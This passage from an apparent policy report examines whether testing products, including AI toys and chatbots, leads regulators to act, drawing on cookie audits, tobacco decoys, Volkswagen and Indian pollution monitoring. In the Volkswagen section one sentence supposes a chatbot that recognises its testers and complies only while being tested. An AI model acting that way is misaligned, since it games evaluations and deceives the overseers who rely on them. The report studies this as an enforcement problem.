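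A private plaintiff might also be able to use Kumma's improvement as evidence. US courts generally don't allow a later repair as proof that the original product was defective, but they may allow it as evidence that a safer design was possible if the maker denies that.

California and New York will ban many AI toys for several years instead of judging each one under existing law. California's ban starts on 1 January 2027 and covers certain chatbot toys for children under 16. New York's starts on 22 February and covers those for children aged 12 and younger. Under these bans, enforcers won't need to show that a toy gave bad advice.

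One test led to a fix without a ban or a court case. Senate staff recorded the data passing between a Miko 3 toy and its maker's servers, and found that anyone could download what appeared to be all of the toy's audio replies (Office of Senator Blackburn). The company took the data down after two senators wrote to it, according to Senator Blumenthal's office (*Blumenthal & Blackburn Demand Answers from Toy Maker for Exposing Sensitive Data*). Blocking public access to a database is much easier than making a language model behave well in every conversation.

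### Chatbots for older users

Campaigners have also tested chatbots that aren't in toys. In August 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate reported that 53% of 1,200 ChatGPT responses to 60 prompts about subjects such as self-harm were harmful. The next month, ParentsTogether Action reported 669 harmful interactions in 50 hours of conversations between Character.AI's chatbots and accounts registered to children, or about one every four and a half minutes.

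These figures drew attention to the companies, but the best-known public case began with a lawsuit over a child's suicide. Several states started investigating Character.AI after that 2024 lawsuit, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The company has since restricted what minors can do on its service. Tests, lawsuits and investigations may each have contributed to that decision, but public evidence doesn't separate their effects.

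Eight state attorneys general filed coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Arizona's suit accuses the company of deceiving residents about ChatGPT's safety. Test results could help such a case if they contradict a specific safety claim that OpenAI made at the time. A high rate of harmful replies is weaker evidence of deception on its own, because the state also has to show that OpenAI led consumers to expect better.

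### Tests that led to no case

The Stanford study of legal research tools seems as suitable for an enforcement action as the tests in the Workado case. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked legal citations, and the researchers found hallucinations in about 17% of its tool's answers. The company said its promise concerned the links to sources, not the whole answer. Ferguson's reasoning about IntelliVision would make that a weak defence if lawyers could reasonably have understood the promise more broadly. Neither the FTC nor any state appears to have brought a case over the claim.

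An earlier audit changed products without any known enforcement. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested facial analysis software from IBM, Microsoft and Face++. The software misidentified the sex of up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, compared with at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test the following year in *Actionable Auditing*. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points at the three companies. At Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered, the rates for darker-skinned women were 31.4% and 22.5%.

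The table compares these two tests with the cases above.

| Who was tested | Did the result contradict an explicit claim? | Public enforcement | Change to the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workado | Yes | FTC order | None required |
| IntelliVision | Yes | FTC order | None required |
| Facebook | No; the issue was discrimination | Federal settlement | New delivery system for housing advertisements |
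| AI toys | Yes for Ropet's photographs; mostly no otherwise | No known federal case | Kumma improved; Alilo's bunny failed again |
| LexisNexis | Arguably | None found | Unclear |
| Facial analysis companies | No | None found | Large improvements |

Both FTC orders in the table concern explicit claims, and neither required a better product. The clearest voluntary improvements came from companies that faced bad publicity, though Kumma's maker had also lost access to OpenAI's models. That makes sense because a company can comply with an advertising order by changing its claims, while its customers may want the product fixed.

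Six examples can't show how often testing leads to enforcement. Anyone who starts with the FTC's orders will find the tests that agencies used and miss the ones they ignored. Both FTC cases ended in settlements, so no court decided whether the test results were good enough. Some of the apparent failures may also have led to investigations, which agencies often keep secret.

A better study would collect every test published in one year that contradicted a named product's advertising, then check three years later what had happened to each. If two of the tests led to cases, the rate would be 20% with 10 tests in total but 2% with 100. The study should also follow similar products that nobody had tested, as Raji and Buolamwini did with Amazon and Kairos, because many AI products improve over three years anyway.

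## Where has cheap testing raised compliance in other fields?

Too few regulators have tested AI products for anyone to know what routine testing would do to compliance. Testing has a longer record with websites, tobacco shops and diesel cars. In 2025, the share of the UK's 1,000 most visited websites that passed a simple check of their advertising cookies rose from 42% to 98%. The share of US shops caught selling tobacco to children fell from 40% to under 9% over fourteen years. A $70,000 road test of three cars exposed a fraud that cost Volkswagen more than $34 billion. Testing wasn't solely responsible for these outcomes, though, because in each case someone with power over the violators also acted on the results.

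### Cookies on British websites

A cookie is a small file that a website stores on a visitor's device. Advertising cookies let companies follow people from one site to another, and UK websites have needed visitors' consent for them since 2011. Few visitors would notice a violation, but anyone can test for one by opening the site in a browser with no cookies and looking at what the site stores.

The Information Commissioner's Office enforces the rule. When the ICO (2025) announced its programme that January, it had already checked the 200 most visited sites and raised concerns with 134 of them. It then extended the checks to the top 1,000. A site failed if it did any of the following:

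- stored non-essential advertising cookies before the visitor had made a choice
- made rejecting those cookies harder than accepting them
- stored them even though the visitor hadn't consented.

In December the ICO (2025) published the results.

| Result | Websites |
|---|---|
| Passed without any contact from the ICO | 415 |
| Failed at first, then passed after the ICO contacted them | 564 |
| Still failing | 21 |

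Of the 585 sites that failed at first, 96% fixed the problem. The ICO began with a letter explaining what was wrong. If that didn't work, it opened an investigation. In 17 cases, about 3% of the failing sites, it issued a preliminary enforcement notice, which warns a company of the order it is likely to face.

The ICO also pressed the companies that supply consent banners. These companies serve nearly 80% of the top 500 sites, and they changed their default settings so that customers who keep the defaults get a lawful banner. That probably helped many smaller sites that the ICO never tested. An agency could try the same approach with the developer of a CV screener that hundreds of employers use.

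The ICO hasn't said what the tests cost. If each took half an hour of staff time at £50 an hour, the first round and one retest of every failing site would cost about £40,000. Writing to companies and investigating them must have cost much more.

The ICO had no comparison group of similar sites that it left alone, so some of the 564 might have improved anyway. But the consent rule was already about fourteen years old, and most of the country's biggest websites were still breaking it. It's hard to believe hundreds of them would have fixed their banners in the same year without the letters.

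A March 2026 study by the web agency ALT Agency seems to contradict the ICO's result. Decision Marketing's *Most top UK websites still breaching cookie regulations* (2026) reports that the agency tested 200 household-name sites and found that 120 set tracking cookies before the visitor consented. All the telecoms companies in the sample did so, as did 90% of the news sites.

ALT included analytics cookies, which measure how people use a site, while the ICO checked only advertising cookies. Analytics cookies have generally needed consent too, though Parliament passed a law in 2025 that exempts some of them. ALT also chose its sites by sector, so some may not be in the ICO's top 1,000. Even if ALT's sample included all 21 sites that were still failing in December, each of the other 99 must have set only analytics cookies, never been tested by the ICO, or complied for a time and then stopped.

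ALT also has a commercial interest in the result, since it is a web agency and can sell businesses the repair. Its managing director, Craig Murphy, urged them to act before they get a letter from the ICO. The ICO has an interest as well, because it was measuring the success of its own campaign. The campaign probably worked on the cookies it checked for but left much other tracking in place. The ICO plans to keep testing the top 1,000 sites periodically, which should show whether the improvement lasts.

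Murphy also said that for most websites the fix is a configuration change that takes a few hours, which may explain why letters were enough. If the fix costs £500 and the penalty for refusing is £50,000, a company should comply once it thinks the chance of being penalised exceeds 1%. Making a chatbot safe for children costs far more than £500, so similar letters would probably persuade fewer companies.

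### Teenagers trying to buy cigarettes

In the early 1990s, US shops routinely broke the laws against selling tobacco to minors. Congress responded in 1992 with the Synar Amendment, which requires every state to ban these sales, enforce the ban and measure how often shops break it. To measure this, the state sends teenagers, unannounced, into a random sample of shops to try to buy tobacco. A shop fails if the clerk agrees to sell.

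The programme's main penalty falls on the state. Each state had to cut its violation rate to 20% or less by fiscal 2003 or risk losing 40% of a federal grant for preventing and treating substance abuse, according to the *FFY 2010 Annual Synar Reports* from SAMHSA, the federal agency that runs the programme. Those grants ranged from about $2.5 million to $223 million in fiscal 2000, so each state risked losing between about $1 million and $89 million.

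Nobody knows what the states spend on these tests, but they don't need very many. A state must estimate its violation rate to within 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence. If the true rate is 20%, a simple random sample needs about

1.96² × 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 683 shops

*What is the potential cost-effectiveness of enforcing a prohibition on the sale* (DiFranza, Peck and colleagues, 2001) gives a highest estimate of $190 million for inspecting 543,000 tobacco outlets four times a year. That is about $87 per inspection, so 683 inspections would cost roughly $60,000, far less than even the smallest state had to lose.

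The national violation rate for tobacco sales to youth fell quickly at first and then more slowly. SAMHSA's *Tobacco Sales to Youth Lowest Ever Reported* gives the lowest rate.

| Fiscal year of the report | Shops that sold to minors |
|---|---|
| 1997 | 40.1% |
| 1999 | 20.5% |
| 2001 | 17.5% |
| 2003 | 14.1% |
| 2008 | 9.9% |
| 2011 | 8.5% |

The worst states improved the most. The highest failure rate in any state fell from 72.7% of shops in 1997 to 16.8% in 2010.

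#### Did the programme cause the fall?

Every state had to take part in the programme, so there are no states without it to compare against. HealthDay reported on a New York state study in which police checks made no difference to whether shops sold cigarettes to children. Controlled studies elsewhere have found large falls in illegal sales, and active enforcement has worked better than just telling shopkeepers about the law.

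The FDA was also fining shops in the late 1990s, which may explain part of the steep early fall in violations. But the Supreme Court ended that programme in March 2000, and the FDA didn't regain authority over tobacco until June 2009. The violation rate fell from 17.5% to 9.9% between the 2001 and 2008 reports, so federal fines can't be the whole explanation.

The threat to the states' grants seems to have worked without anyone carrying it out, at least in the early years. GAO, Congress's auditor, reported in *Synar Amendment Implementation* (2001) that ten states missed their targets between 1997 and 1999, but none lost grant money. At first, states successfully argued that extraordinary circumstances had hindered their inspections. States that missed the 1999 target could instead commit their own money to the problem, equal to 1% of the grant for each percentage point they missed by. A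 state with a $50 million grant that missed by five points would have to commit $2.5 million, rather than lose $20 million. The smaller sum was probably a more believable threat, because few officials would want to take $20 million from addiction treatment.

For fiscal 1999, 28 states reported penalising retailers or clerks. Florida fined 93% of the merchants it caught, usually between $250 and $1,000 each. Other states reported only warnings or citations, or no specific penalties.

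#### States marking their own work

States ran the tests themselves and could lose money over the results, which GAO warned gave them a reason to report low rates. A state could lower its rate without inventing results by using younger decoys. In Tennessee, decoys aged 14 and 15 were able to buy tobacco 16% of the time, compared with 51% for those aged 16 and 17. If half the decoys came from each group, the state's violation rate would be 33.5%. If 90% came from the younger group, it would be 19.5%, just under the 20% target, even though no shop had changed its behaviour.

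GAO found that 43 states used 14- and 15-year-olds in tobacco inspections for fiscal 1999, including 16 that used them in more than half of their inspections. Officials in Tennessee and Texas said they had taken the teenagers who were willing to help. For fiscal 1998, 40 states didn't know how accurate their lists of tobacco outlets were, so their samples may have missed some shops.

These problems make the exact rates unreliable, especially for comparing states. They would explain the fall from 40.1% to 8.5% only if states had moved towards younger decoys or easier tests year after year. Some of that may have happened, but most of the fall probably reflects a real improvement.

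#### The later rise

The national rate slowly rose again, to 9.6% by fiscal 2018, according to SAMHSA's *Evidence of the Synar Program's Success*. Rates in some states have risen much more since then. Wisconsin's rate rose from 5.5% in 2019 to 14.1% in 2021, then fell to 11.8% in 2024, according to the Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *Wisconsin Underage Tobacco and Vape Sales Decreased in 2024* (2025). North Dakota's rate rose from 5.3% in 2019 to 16.6% in 2024, according to North Dakota Health and Human Services' *Annual Synar Report FFY 2025*.

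These increases may reflect a change in the decoys rather than more careless shops. In December 2019 Congress raised the minimum age for buying tobacco from 18 to 21, so states could use older decoys, who are harder to tell from legal customers. The California Department of Public Health (2025) notes that its decoys were 15 or 16 until 2018, 18 to 20 from 2019 to 2023, and a mixture after that. A regulator tracking an AI product over several years faces a similar problem if it has to keep rewriting its test.

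#### Did fewer teenagers smoke?

Getting shops to obey the law against selling tobacco to minors was meant to reduce smoking, and researchers disagree about whether it did. In *Enforcement of underage sales laws as a predictor of daily smoking*, DiFranza, Savageau and Fletcher (2009) analysed a national survey of 16,244 students, nearly all aged 15 to 17. For each extra percentage point of compliance in a student's state, the odds that the student smoked daily were 2% lower, after allowing for cigarette prices and the student's background. They estimated that between 1997 and 2003 better compliance had cut the odds of daily smoking by 20.8% and higher prices had cut them by 47%.

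The first estimate is quite uncertain. The researchers' margin of error runs from 1% to 4% per point, which implies a total reduction of about 10% to 35%. They also found no significant effect on whether students had ever tried tobacco, as they had expected, because beginners usually get cigarettes from friends.

Fichtenberg and Glantz had reached the opposite conclusion in 2002, after reviewing eight earlier studies. They found no sign that communities with more law-abiding shops had fewer young smokers. In five controlled studies, smoking was 1.5 percentage points lower where there was a programme against illegal sales, but the true difference could have been anything from 6 points lower to 2.9 points higher, a range too wide to rule out a useful effect. The Centre for Reviews and Dissemination's *Youth access interventions do not affect youth smoking*, a critical summary of their review,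 adds that they searched only one database and combined very different programmes.

*Revisiting the Effects of Tobacco Retailer Compliance Inspections on Youth Tobacco Use* (Feng and Pesko, 2019) also casts doubt on the effect. It studied the first six years of the FDA's later programme of undercover purchases and found mostly no effect on youth tobacco use. Feng and Pesko suggest one reason may be that the FDA's decoys can't lie about their age or use fake identification. Real teenagers can, so a shop could pass every inspection and still sell to them. SAMHSA reports that the share of underage smokers who usually bought their own cigarettes in shops fell from 38.7% in 1995 to 14% in 2011. That fits with shops becoming stricter, but the other 86% usually got their cigarettes in other ways.

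Undercover testing probably raised compliance a lot and perhaps improved health somewhat. Anyone who tests AI toys with scripted children should expect a similar gap between compliance and actual benefit, because makers will improve the behaviour that the scripts measure.

### Three diesel cars in California

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, began the Volkswagen tests to show that diesel cars could be clean, not to look for fraud. It assumed that diesels sold in the US would be clean because US limits were so strict. It hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of three cars on ordinary roads. The study cost $70,000, according to WVU Magazine's *Double Exposure* (2016). The cost was low partly because the university already worked with portable measuring equipment, which sells for about $250,000.

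*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) compared three diesel cars' emissions of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, with the legal limit. The engineers couldn't find diesel cars to rent on the East Coast, so they went to Los Angeles, where they got a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5 from two rental companies and a private owner. Graduate students drove the cars in California on motorways, city streets and mountain roads, and took the Passat on a trip of nearly 4,000 km to Washington State and back.

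| Car | In the laboratory | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | About 40% of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | Not tested | Within the limit, except on a hilly route (about 10 times) |

The laboratory belonged to the California Air Resources Board (CARB), one of the two agencies responsible for enforcing the limit. Both Volkswagens clearly passed its standard test because Volkswagen had written software that detected the test and turned on the full emissions controls only while it ran. A chatbot that recognises its testers could also comply only during testing.

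Two official testing programmes missed Volkswagen's defeat devices for years. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) explains that US carmakers test their own cars after selling them, and that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) checked only a few dozen vehicles a year. More tests of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because the cars would have passed those too.

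Thompson and colleagues warned against drawing general conclusions from three cars. Their results also couldn't prove that Volkswagen had cheated, since a fault or unusual driving conditions might have caused the high readings. But the gap between the road and laboratory results was large enough to require an explanation.

#### Sixteen months of excuses

Engineers at the university centre CAFEE tested the cars between March and May 2013 and submitted their report in May 2014 (CAFEE, 2019). EPA and CARB started asking questions. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions, and in late 2014 it recalled cars for a repair that made little difference (Claims Journal, 2015).

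The agencies kept testing. A carmaker can't sell a model in the US without a government certificate, and the agencies made clear that they wouldn't certify Volkswagen's 2016 diesels until the company had properly explained the emissions. On 3 September 2015, Volkswagen's engineers admitted to CARB that they had used a "defeat device". On 18 September, 16 months after the university had submitted its report, EPA formally accused the company of breaking the law.

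In the US, where the case covered about 590,000 cars, Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies, agreed to a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and paid another $1.5 billion in civil cases, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Settlements and other costs brought the total to over $34 billion, according to ICCT's *Ten Years After Dieselgate*. Volkswagen had put the illegal software in nearly 11 million cars worldwide. ICCT's *10 years after Dieselgate* (2025) reports that further testing found excess emissions in diesels from virtually every manufacturer.

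An earlier case helped make this one possible. In the late 1990s, US agencies found that several truck engine manufacturers had used software that made their engines behave differently in the laboratory. Their $1 billion settlement required them to pay for research on real-world pollution. The West Virginia engineers worked with the manufacturers to develop a mobile measuring system, which made testing cheaper and led to the equipment used to catch Volkswagen.

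#### A test that is harder to recognise

EPA changed its procedures a week after accusing Volkswagen. *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing* (Bunker, 2015), a one-page letter, told carmakers to expect extra tests under any driving conditions that might reasonably occur in normal use. It didn't specify the tests. A carmaker can program a car to recognise the standard test, but can't easily do that for a test it has never seen.

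The European Union went further and, from 2017, approved new models only if they passed a tougher laboratory test and a drive on public roads with measuring equipment attached, according to the European Commission's research centre, the JRC. The first version of the road test let cars emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit. Even so, TU Dresden's *3 Lessons from the diesel emission scandal* (2025) credits the change with bringing diesel cars into line with the requirements. Before that, nitrogen oxide emissions from new diesels had sometimes risen even as the limits became stricter.

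The $70,000 study exposed the problem, but the new rules did more to raise compliance, because they made every carmaker pass a similar test before selling a new model. The rules did not affect cars already on the road. The ICCT (2025) estimates that 16 million European diesels with suspicious emissions are still in use, 11 million of them with extreme levels.

Europe and the US had the same evidence against Volkswagen. *Dieselgate 10-year anniversary*, by the campaign group Transport & Environment, reports that the US made the company buy back or repair its cars, while Europe did much less about the old ones. Finding the violation was equally cheap in both places, so the difference must lie in what governments could do, or chose to do, afterward.

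### What the three tests had behind them

The results of these tests left little room for argument. They showed whether a site stored an advertising cookie before the visitor had chosen, whether a clerk sold the cigarettes, and whether a car was under the limit or 35 times over it. A test of an advertised accuracy figure can be just as clear, but New York's bias audits have no pass mark.

Someone was also ready to act on the results, or had to. The ICO had publicly committed to bringing all 1,000 sites into compliance. States had to test shops every year and report the results to a federal agency. EPA and CARB had to decide whether to certify Volkswagen's next models, so they couldn't set the university's report aside. An agency that receives evidence about a chatbot usually has no such decision to make, so it can ignore the evidence.

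Violators also knew what would happen if they did nothing. Officials could issue a notice, withhold a grant or refuse a certificate without first winning a lawsuit. They rarely had to do so. The ICO sent 17 preliminary notices for 585 failing sites, and no state lost its grant in Synar's first three years. The FTC usually has no such quick step to threaten when a company overstates what its AI can do.

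Three successes can't prove that these conditions are enough, or even that all of them are necessary. In two of the cases, easy compliance may have mattered as much, since fixing a cookie banner takes a few hours and asking a customer for identification takes a few seconds. Other fields have had cheaper or better measurement with little improvement in compliance, as happened with the pollution monitors on Indian factories.

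## Where has better measurement changed little?

By early 2019, more than a hundred factories in Surat, a textile city in the Indian state of Gujarat, had chimney monitors that sent readings to the state's pollution regulator all day. These factories polluted about as much as similar ones that sent no readings. When the same regulator doubled its inspections of some factories in an earlier experiment, their compliance barely rose. Emissions fell clearly only in a third experiment, in which factories needed a permit for every kilogram of dust their monitors recorded.

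Because lotteries assigned the factories to groups, these results are better evidence of cause and effect than the fall in US tobacco sales to minors, which had no comparison group.

### Monitors on Surat's chimneys

*Continuous Emissions Monitoring Systems (CEMS) in India* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2020) studied 373 plants, nearly all in textiles. The legal limit was 150 milligrams of dust per cubic metre of chimney gas, and more than 70% of the plants exceeded it at the start. Inspectors checked compliance by drawing a sample from the chimney, then drying and weighing the dust. Most of the new continuous monitors instead detected the electric charge of particles passing a probe. Each plant had to buy its own monitor, which cost roughly $2,800 to $4,200.

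Eleven plants tried the monitors first. A lottery then split the rest into three groups with different installation dates, so the researchers could compare the 141 plants in the first group with the 139 in the last. In the end, 97% of the working plants in the first group sent readings to the regulator, and none in the last group did.

It took years to get trustworthy readings. Someone has to calibrate each monitor against hand-collected samples, and independent calibrations showed that when the plants arranged this themselves, the readings were much too low. An experiment on how auditors are paid had already found Gujarat's pollution audits unreliable for a similar reason. After recalibration, the monitors agreed closely with the samples, with a correlation of about 0.88.

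The researchers took new samples from both groups between December 2018 and March 2019. Average dust levels had fallen from 338 milligrams to 185, but both groups had improved. Sudarshan (2023) points out in *Monitoring Industrial Pollution in India* that without the comparison group, the researchers might have credited the monitors with the whole improvement.

In the comparison least affected by a few very dirty plants, emissions were about 5% higher in the group with monitors, with a margin of error from 14% lower to 28% higher. That range doesn't rule out a small benefit, but a large one looks unlikely. The researchers also found no difference in how dark the plants' smoke was.

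### What the regulator did with the readings

The regulator planned to use the data to identify the five plants with the worst readings above the limit each week, and to respond more severely the longer a plant stayed among them. Sudarshan later checked which of these steps it had carried out.

| Weeks among the five worst | Planned response | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Text message and email | Carried out |
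| 2 | Warning letter | Carried out |
| 3 | Meeting with managers | Carried out |
| 4 | Visit and hand-collected sample | No more common than in the comparison group |
| After failing that sample | Legal notice | No more common than in the comparison group |

Greenstone and colleagues offer several explanations for the lack of effect. One is that 40% of the comparison plants had also installed monitors. If those plants cut their emissions too, perhaps because they expected the regulator to start watching, the difference between the groups would shrink. That is possible, but the regulator couldn't yet see those plants' readings.

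Their other explanations, which concern the regulator, are more convincing. The regulator had no settled way of acting on the data. It formally adopted the plan only in April 2018 and began the site visits that September, three months before the final survey. It also couldn't use a monitor reading to punish a plant, because Indian law accepted only samples inspectors had collected in person.

The law explains why the monitor readings led to no penalties, but not why they led to no extra inspections. An inspector could have responded to a high reading by visiting the plant and collecting a sample that would count in court. *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2023) reports that the regulator never made the readings part of its routine for choosing which plants to inspect. Sudarshan found that plants were more likely to receive a legal notice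 when hand-collected samples showed very high pollution, but not when monitor readings were high.

The regulator was therefore relying on the worse of its two sources. Sudarshan shows readings from one plant that appears to have cut its emissions during inspections and raised them afterwards, much as Volkswagen's cars cut theirs only during laboratory tests.

Even if the regulator had followed its plan perfectly, most violators would have heard little from it. About 110 of the plants with monitors were still operating. If a third of them exceeded the limit, roughly the share that did in the final samples, there were about 37 violators, and at least 32 of them would have received no message in any given week.

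IGC's *Building environmental regulation that enables growth* separates the two questions behind the study: whether technology can give a regulator better information, and whether better information improves enforcement. In Surat, technology eventually gave the regulator better information, but that information did not improve enforcement.

### Twice as many inspections

The earlier experiment ran from 2009 to 2011 and covered 960 plants in Gujarat. Researchers worked with the regulator to roughly double the inspections at half of the plants (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018). The regulator normally chose which plants to visit, but a lottery assigned the extra inspections. Nobody told the officials who decided on penalties which plants were in which group, according to the *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018).

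*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2014), an earlier version of the study, reported that compliance rose by about four percentage points. If the inspections had made no difference, chance would have produced a gap that large about 9% of the time. Average pollution didn't fall significantly. Most of the plants that improved had been just above the legal limit and moved to just below it.

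The extra inspections uncovered many more violations, and the regulator sent out many more citations. But the inspections did not find more plants polluting at over five times the limit, which were the ones the regulator usually punished. It could punish them harshly by cutting off their water and electricity, and the typical closure lasted 24 days. Microeconomic Insights' *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India* explains that the risk for other plants was so low that an average plant could expect no penalty even if inspectors came every day.

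The experiment doubled the chance of detection for plants whose chance of a penalty after detection was close to zero. The figures in the supplement imply that even after a reading above five times the limit, the regulator left the plant alone about 70% of the time, though in some of those cases the plant had probably promised or made improvements.

#### Why targeted inspections did more

The regulator already had a rough idea of which plants were dirtiest. Half of the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those it suspected most might receive ten. Duflo and colleagues modeled these choices and estimated that inspections of plants the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections.

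As a hypothetical example, suppose 50 of 1,000 plants are extreme polluters, and the regulator punishes only those. If it inspects 200 plants at random, it will find about 10 of the 50. If it instead inspects 200 plants it suspects, and 15% of them turn out to be extreme polluters, it will find 30, which gives it three times as many cases it is willing to pursue for the same amount of work.

The regulator still had limited information. It judged a plant's pollution for a whole year from a couple of checks lasting about half an hour each. Duflo and colleagues therefore conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions. It could reveal extreme polluters that the regulator had missed and let the government replace rare, harsh penalties with smaller, predictable ones. Microeconomic Insights compares the existing system to impounding the car of one speeding driver in a hundred.

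The researchers also sent some plants letters reminding them of the pollution limits. The letters had no significant effect, although letters seem to have worked in the UK cookie programme. The cost of complying may explain the difference. Fixing a cookie banner is a one-off job, but a factory has to pay to run its filters and scrubbers every day. Nearly all the Gujarat plants already had this equipment, but many weren't using it enough.

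### When the readings cost money

In September 2019 the regulator started a market in dust emissions in Surat. Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 162 plants to the market and left 156 under the old rules (*Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?*). The regulator required every plant in both groups to have a monitor, so the monitors can't explain a difference between the groups.

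The market worked like this:

1. The regulator capped the total dust that the 162 plants could emit in each period of four to six weeks.
2. It issued permits for that amount, each covering one kilogram. It gave 80% of them to the plants for free and offered the rest at auction.
3. Plants that expected to emit more than their permits allowed could buy from plants that expected to emit less.
4. At the end of the period, the regulator compared each plant's recorded emissions with its permits and fined it 200 rupees for every kilogram it was short.

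Plants paid a deposit, and the regulator deducted any fines from it. If a monitor stopped sending data, the regulator filled the gap with a high estimate, and raised the estimate further as more data went missing. A plant therefore couldn't save money by unplugging its monitor.

Permits sold for between 5 and 16 rupees a kilogram. At 12 rupees, a plant that was short by 500 kilograms could buy enough permits for 6,000 rupees or risk a fine of 100,000. Buying made sense if the chance of a fine was above 6%, and the regulator soon showed that it was much higher by fining both plants that fell short in the first period. One of them hadn't paid its deposit, so the regulator closed it for two weeks and collected 652,000 rupees, more than ten times what the permits would have cost.

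Plants in the market emitted 20% to 30% less dust than the others. They held enough permits 99% of the time, or 97% without the extra permits the regulator gave plants closed by the Covid-19 lockdown. Greenstone and colleagues also estimate that the market made it 11% cheaper to reach a given level of emissions, because the plants that could cut pollution most cheaply cut more of it.

The 99% figure is often compared with a compliance rate of 66% under the old rules. That 66% is the share of the market's own plants that met the old limit before trading began, although Down To Earth's *Can pollution markets work?* attributes it to plants outside the market. The share among the comparison plants was 72%. The 99% and 66% rates also measure different things, because a dirty plant could comply with the market's rules by buying permits instead of polluting less. The fall in emissions is better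 evidence that the market worked.

Fines may not explain all of that fall. The regulator lowered the cap from 280 tonnes a month to 170 after the monitors showed that it had set the first cap too high. Plants in the market therefore faced a stricter limit as well as more reliable enforcement, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

### What carries over to AI products

An agency that receives monthly test results on hundreds of chatbots could easily end up like the regulator in Surat. It might send emails and hold meetings, then stop before any step that takes a lawyer's time. If the agency tests 100 products, finds violations in 40 and sues over the worst two, the companies behind the other 38 may conclude that they won't be sued.

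The inspection experiment suggests that cheap tests would be better used to help an agency decide where to use its expensive staff time. Testing 1,000 products would reveal some of the worst violators that nobody had complained about. It would do little about ordinary violations unless the agency also had a cheaper way to respond than a lawsuit.

If New York City applied the market's rule on missing data to hiring and treated a missing bias audit as a bad one, employers would gain less by posting nothing. But the city would still have to find out which employers use hiring software, whereas the regulator in Surat knew where every chimney was. Chatbots, toys and text detectors are easier to list because their makers advertise them, but these products change far more often than a factory does.

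The legal obstacle in Surat matters less for false advertising of AI products in the US, because the FTC can use other people's tests, as it did against Workado. The FTC's limited power to fine is the bigger obstacle.

Surat's monitors also sent their readings only to the regulator, so customers, journalists and lawyers never saw them. AI test results are often public, as PIRG's toy tests were, and shops can act on them without waiting for a regulator. The Surat experiment is therefore weak evidence of what published tests can achieve when regulators do nothing.

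Dust is simpler to measure than most of what AI products do. There was one legal limit, and the market could treat a kilogram from every chimney the same. An advertised accuracy figure is almost as simple, because the company has set its own limit. If it promises 98% and delivers 90%, anyone can calculate the shortfall. Unsafe replies to children are harder to add up, because ten crude jokes don't equal one reply that encourages suicide. A regulator would struggle to set a price per reply, but it could charge a company for each day the company leaves a confirmed failure unrepaired.

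## Who should run the tests, and who should act on the results?

A company shouldn't choose and pay the people who audit its AI product unless someone else checks their work. In Gujarat, auditors hired by the factories they inspected often passed factories that broke pollution limits. Auditors reported far more accurately when they were assigned by lottery and paid from a central fund. Public agencies, private litigants and outsiders who publish their results can all test products without the company's money. Outsiders are often good at finding violations, but public agencies are better placed to make a whole market comply.

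### When the company pays the auditor

Since 1996, Gujarat has required many polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year and send the report to the state's regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied this system at 473 factories. A proper audit cost roughly 40,000 rupees, but factories reported paying 24,000 on average, and auditors said a report could cost as little as 10,000 (about $200). At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the pollution readings.

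The researchers sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat some of the measurements. These were the results for dust from boilers under the ordinary system:

| Dust reading | Auditors' reports | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 75% of the limit | 20% | 22% |
| Between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% |
| Above the limit | 7% | 59% |

An invented reading just under the limit let the factory pass without looking suspiciously clean.

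For about half of the factories, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

- A lottery assigned each factory its auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers repeated a random fifth of the auditor's readings, without warning.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

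Under the ordinary system, auditors overstated the share of readings within the limits by 29 percentage points. The changes cut that error to about 5 points. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from recruiting better auditors.

The factories' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), almost entirely because the dirtiest factories improved. The share of readings within the limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues link this pattern to the regulator reserving its harshest penalties for extreme polluters. Honest audits put those factories at risk of penalties, whereas the regulator couldn't punish anyone based on the Surat monitors' readings.

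The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. The researchers tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per factory, including new pollution equipment, and brought benefits worth $7,300. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the engineers who repeated the measurements might have started colluding with the auditors.

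### California's chatbot audits

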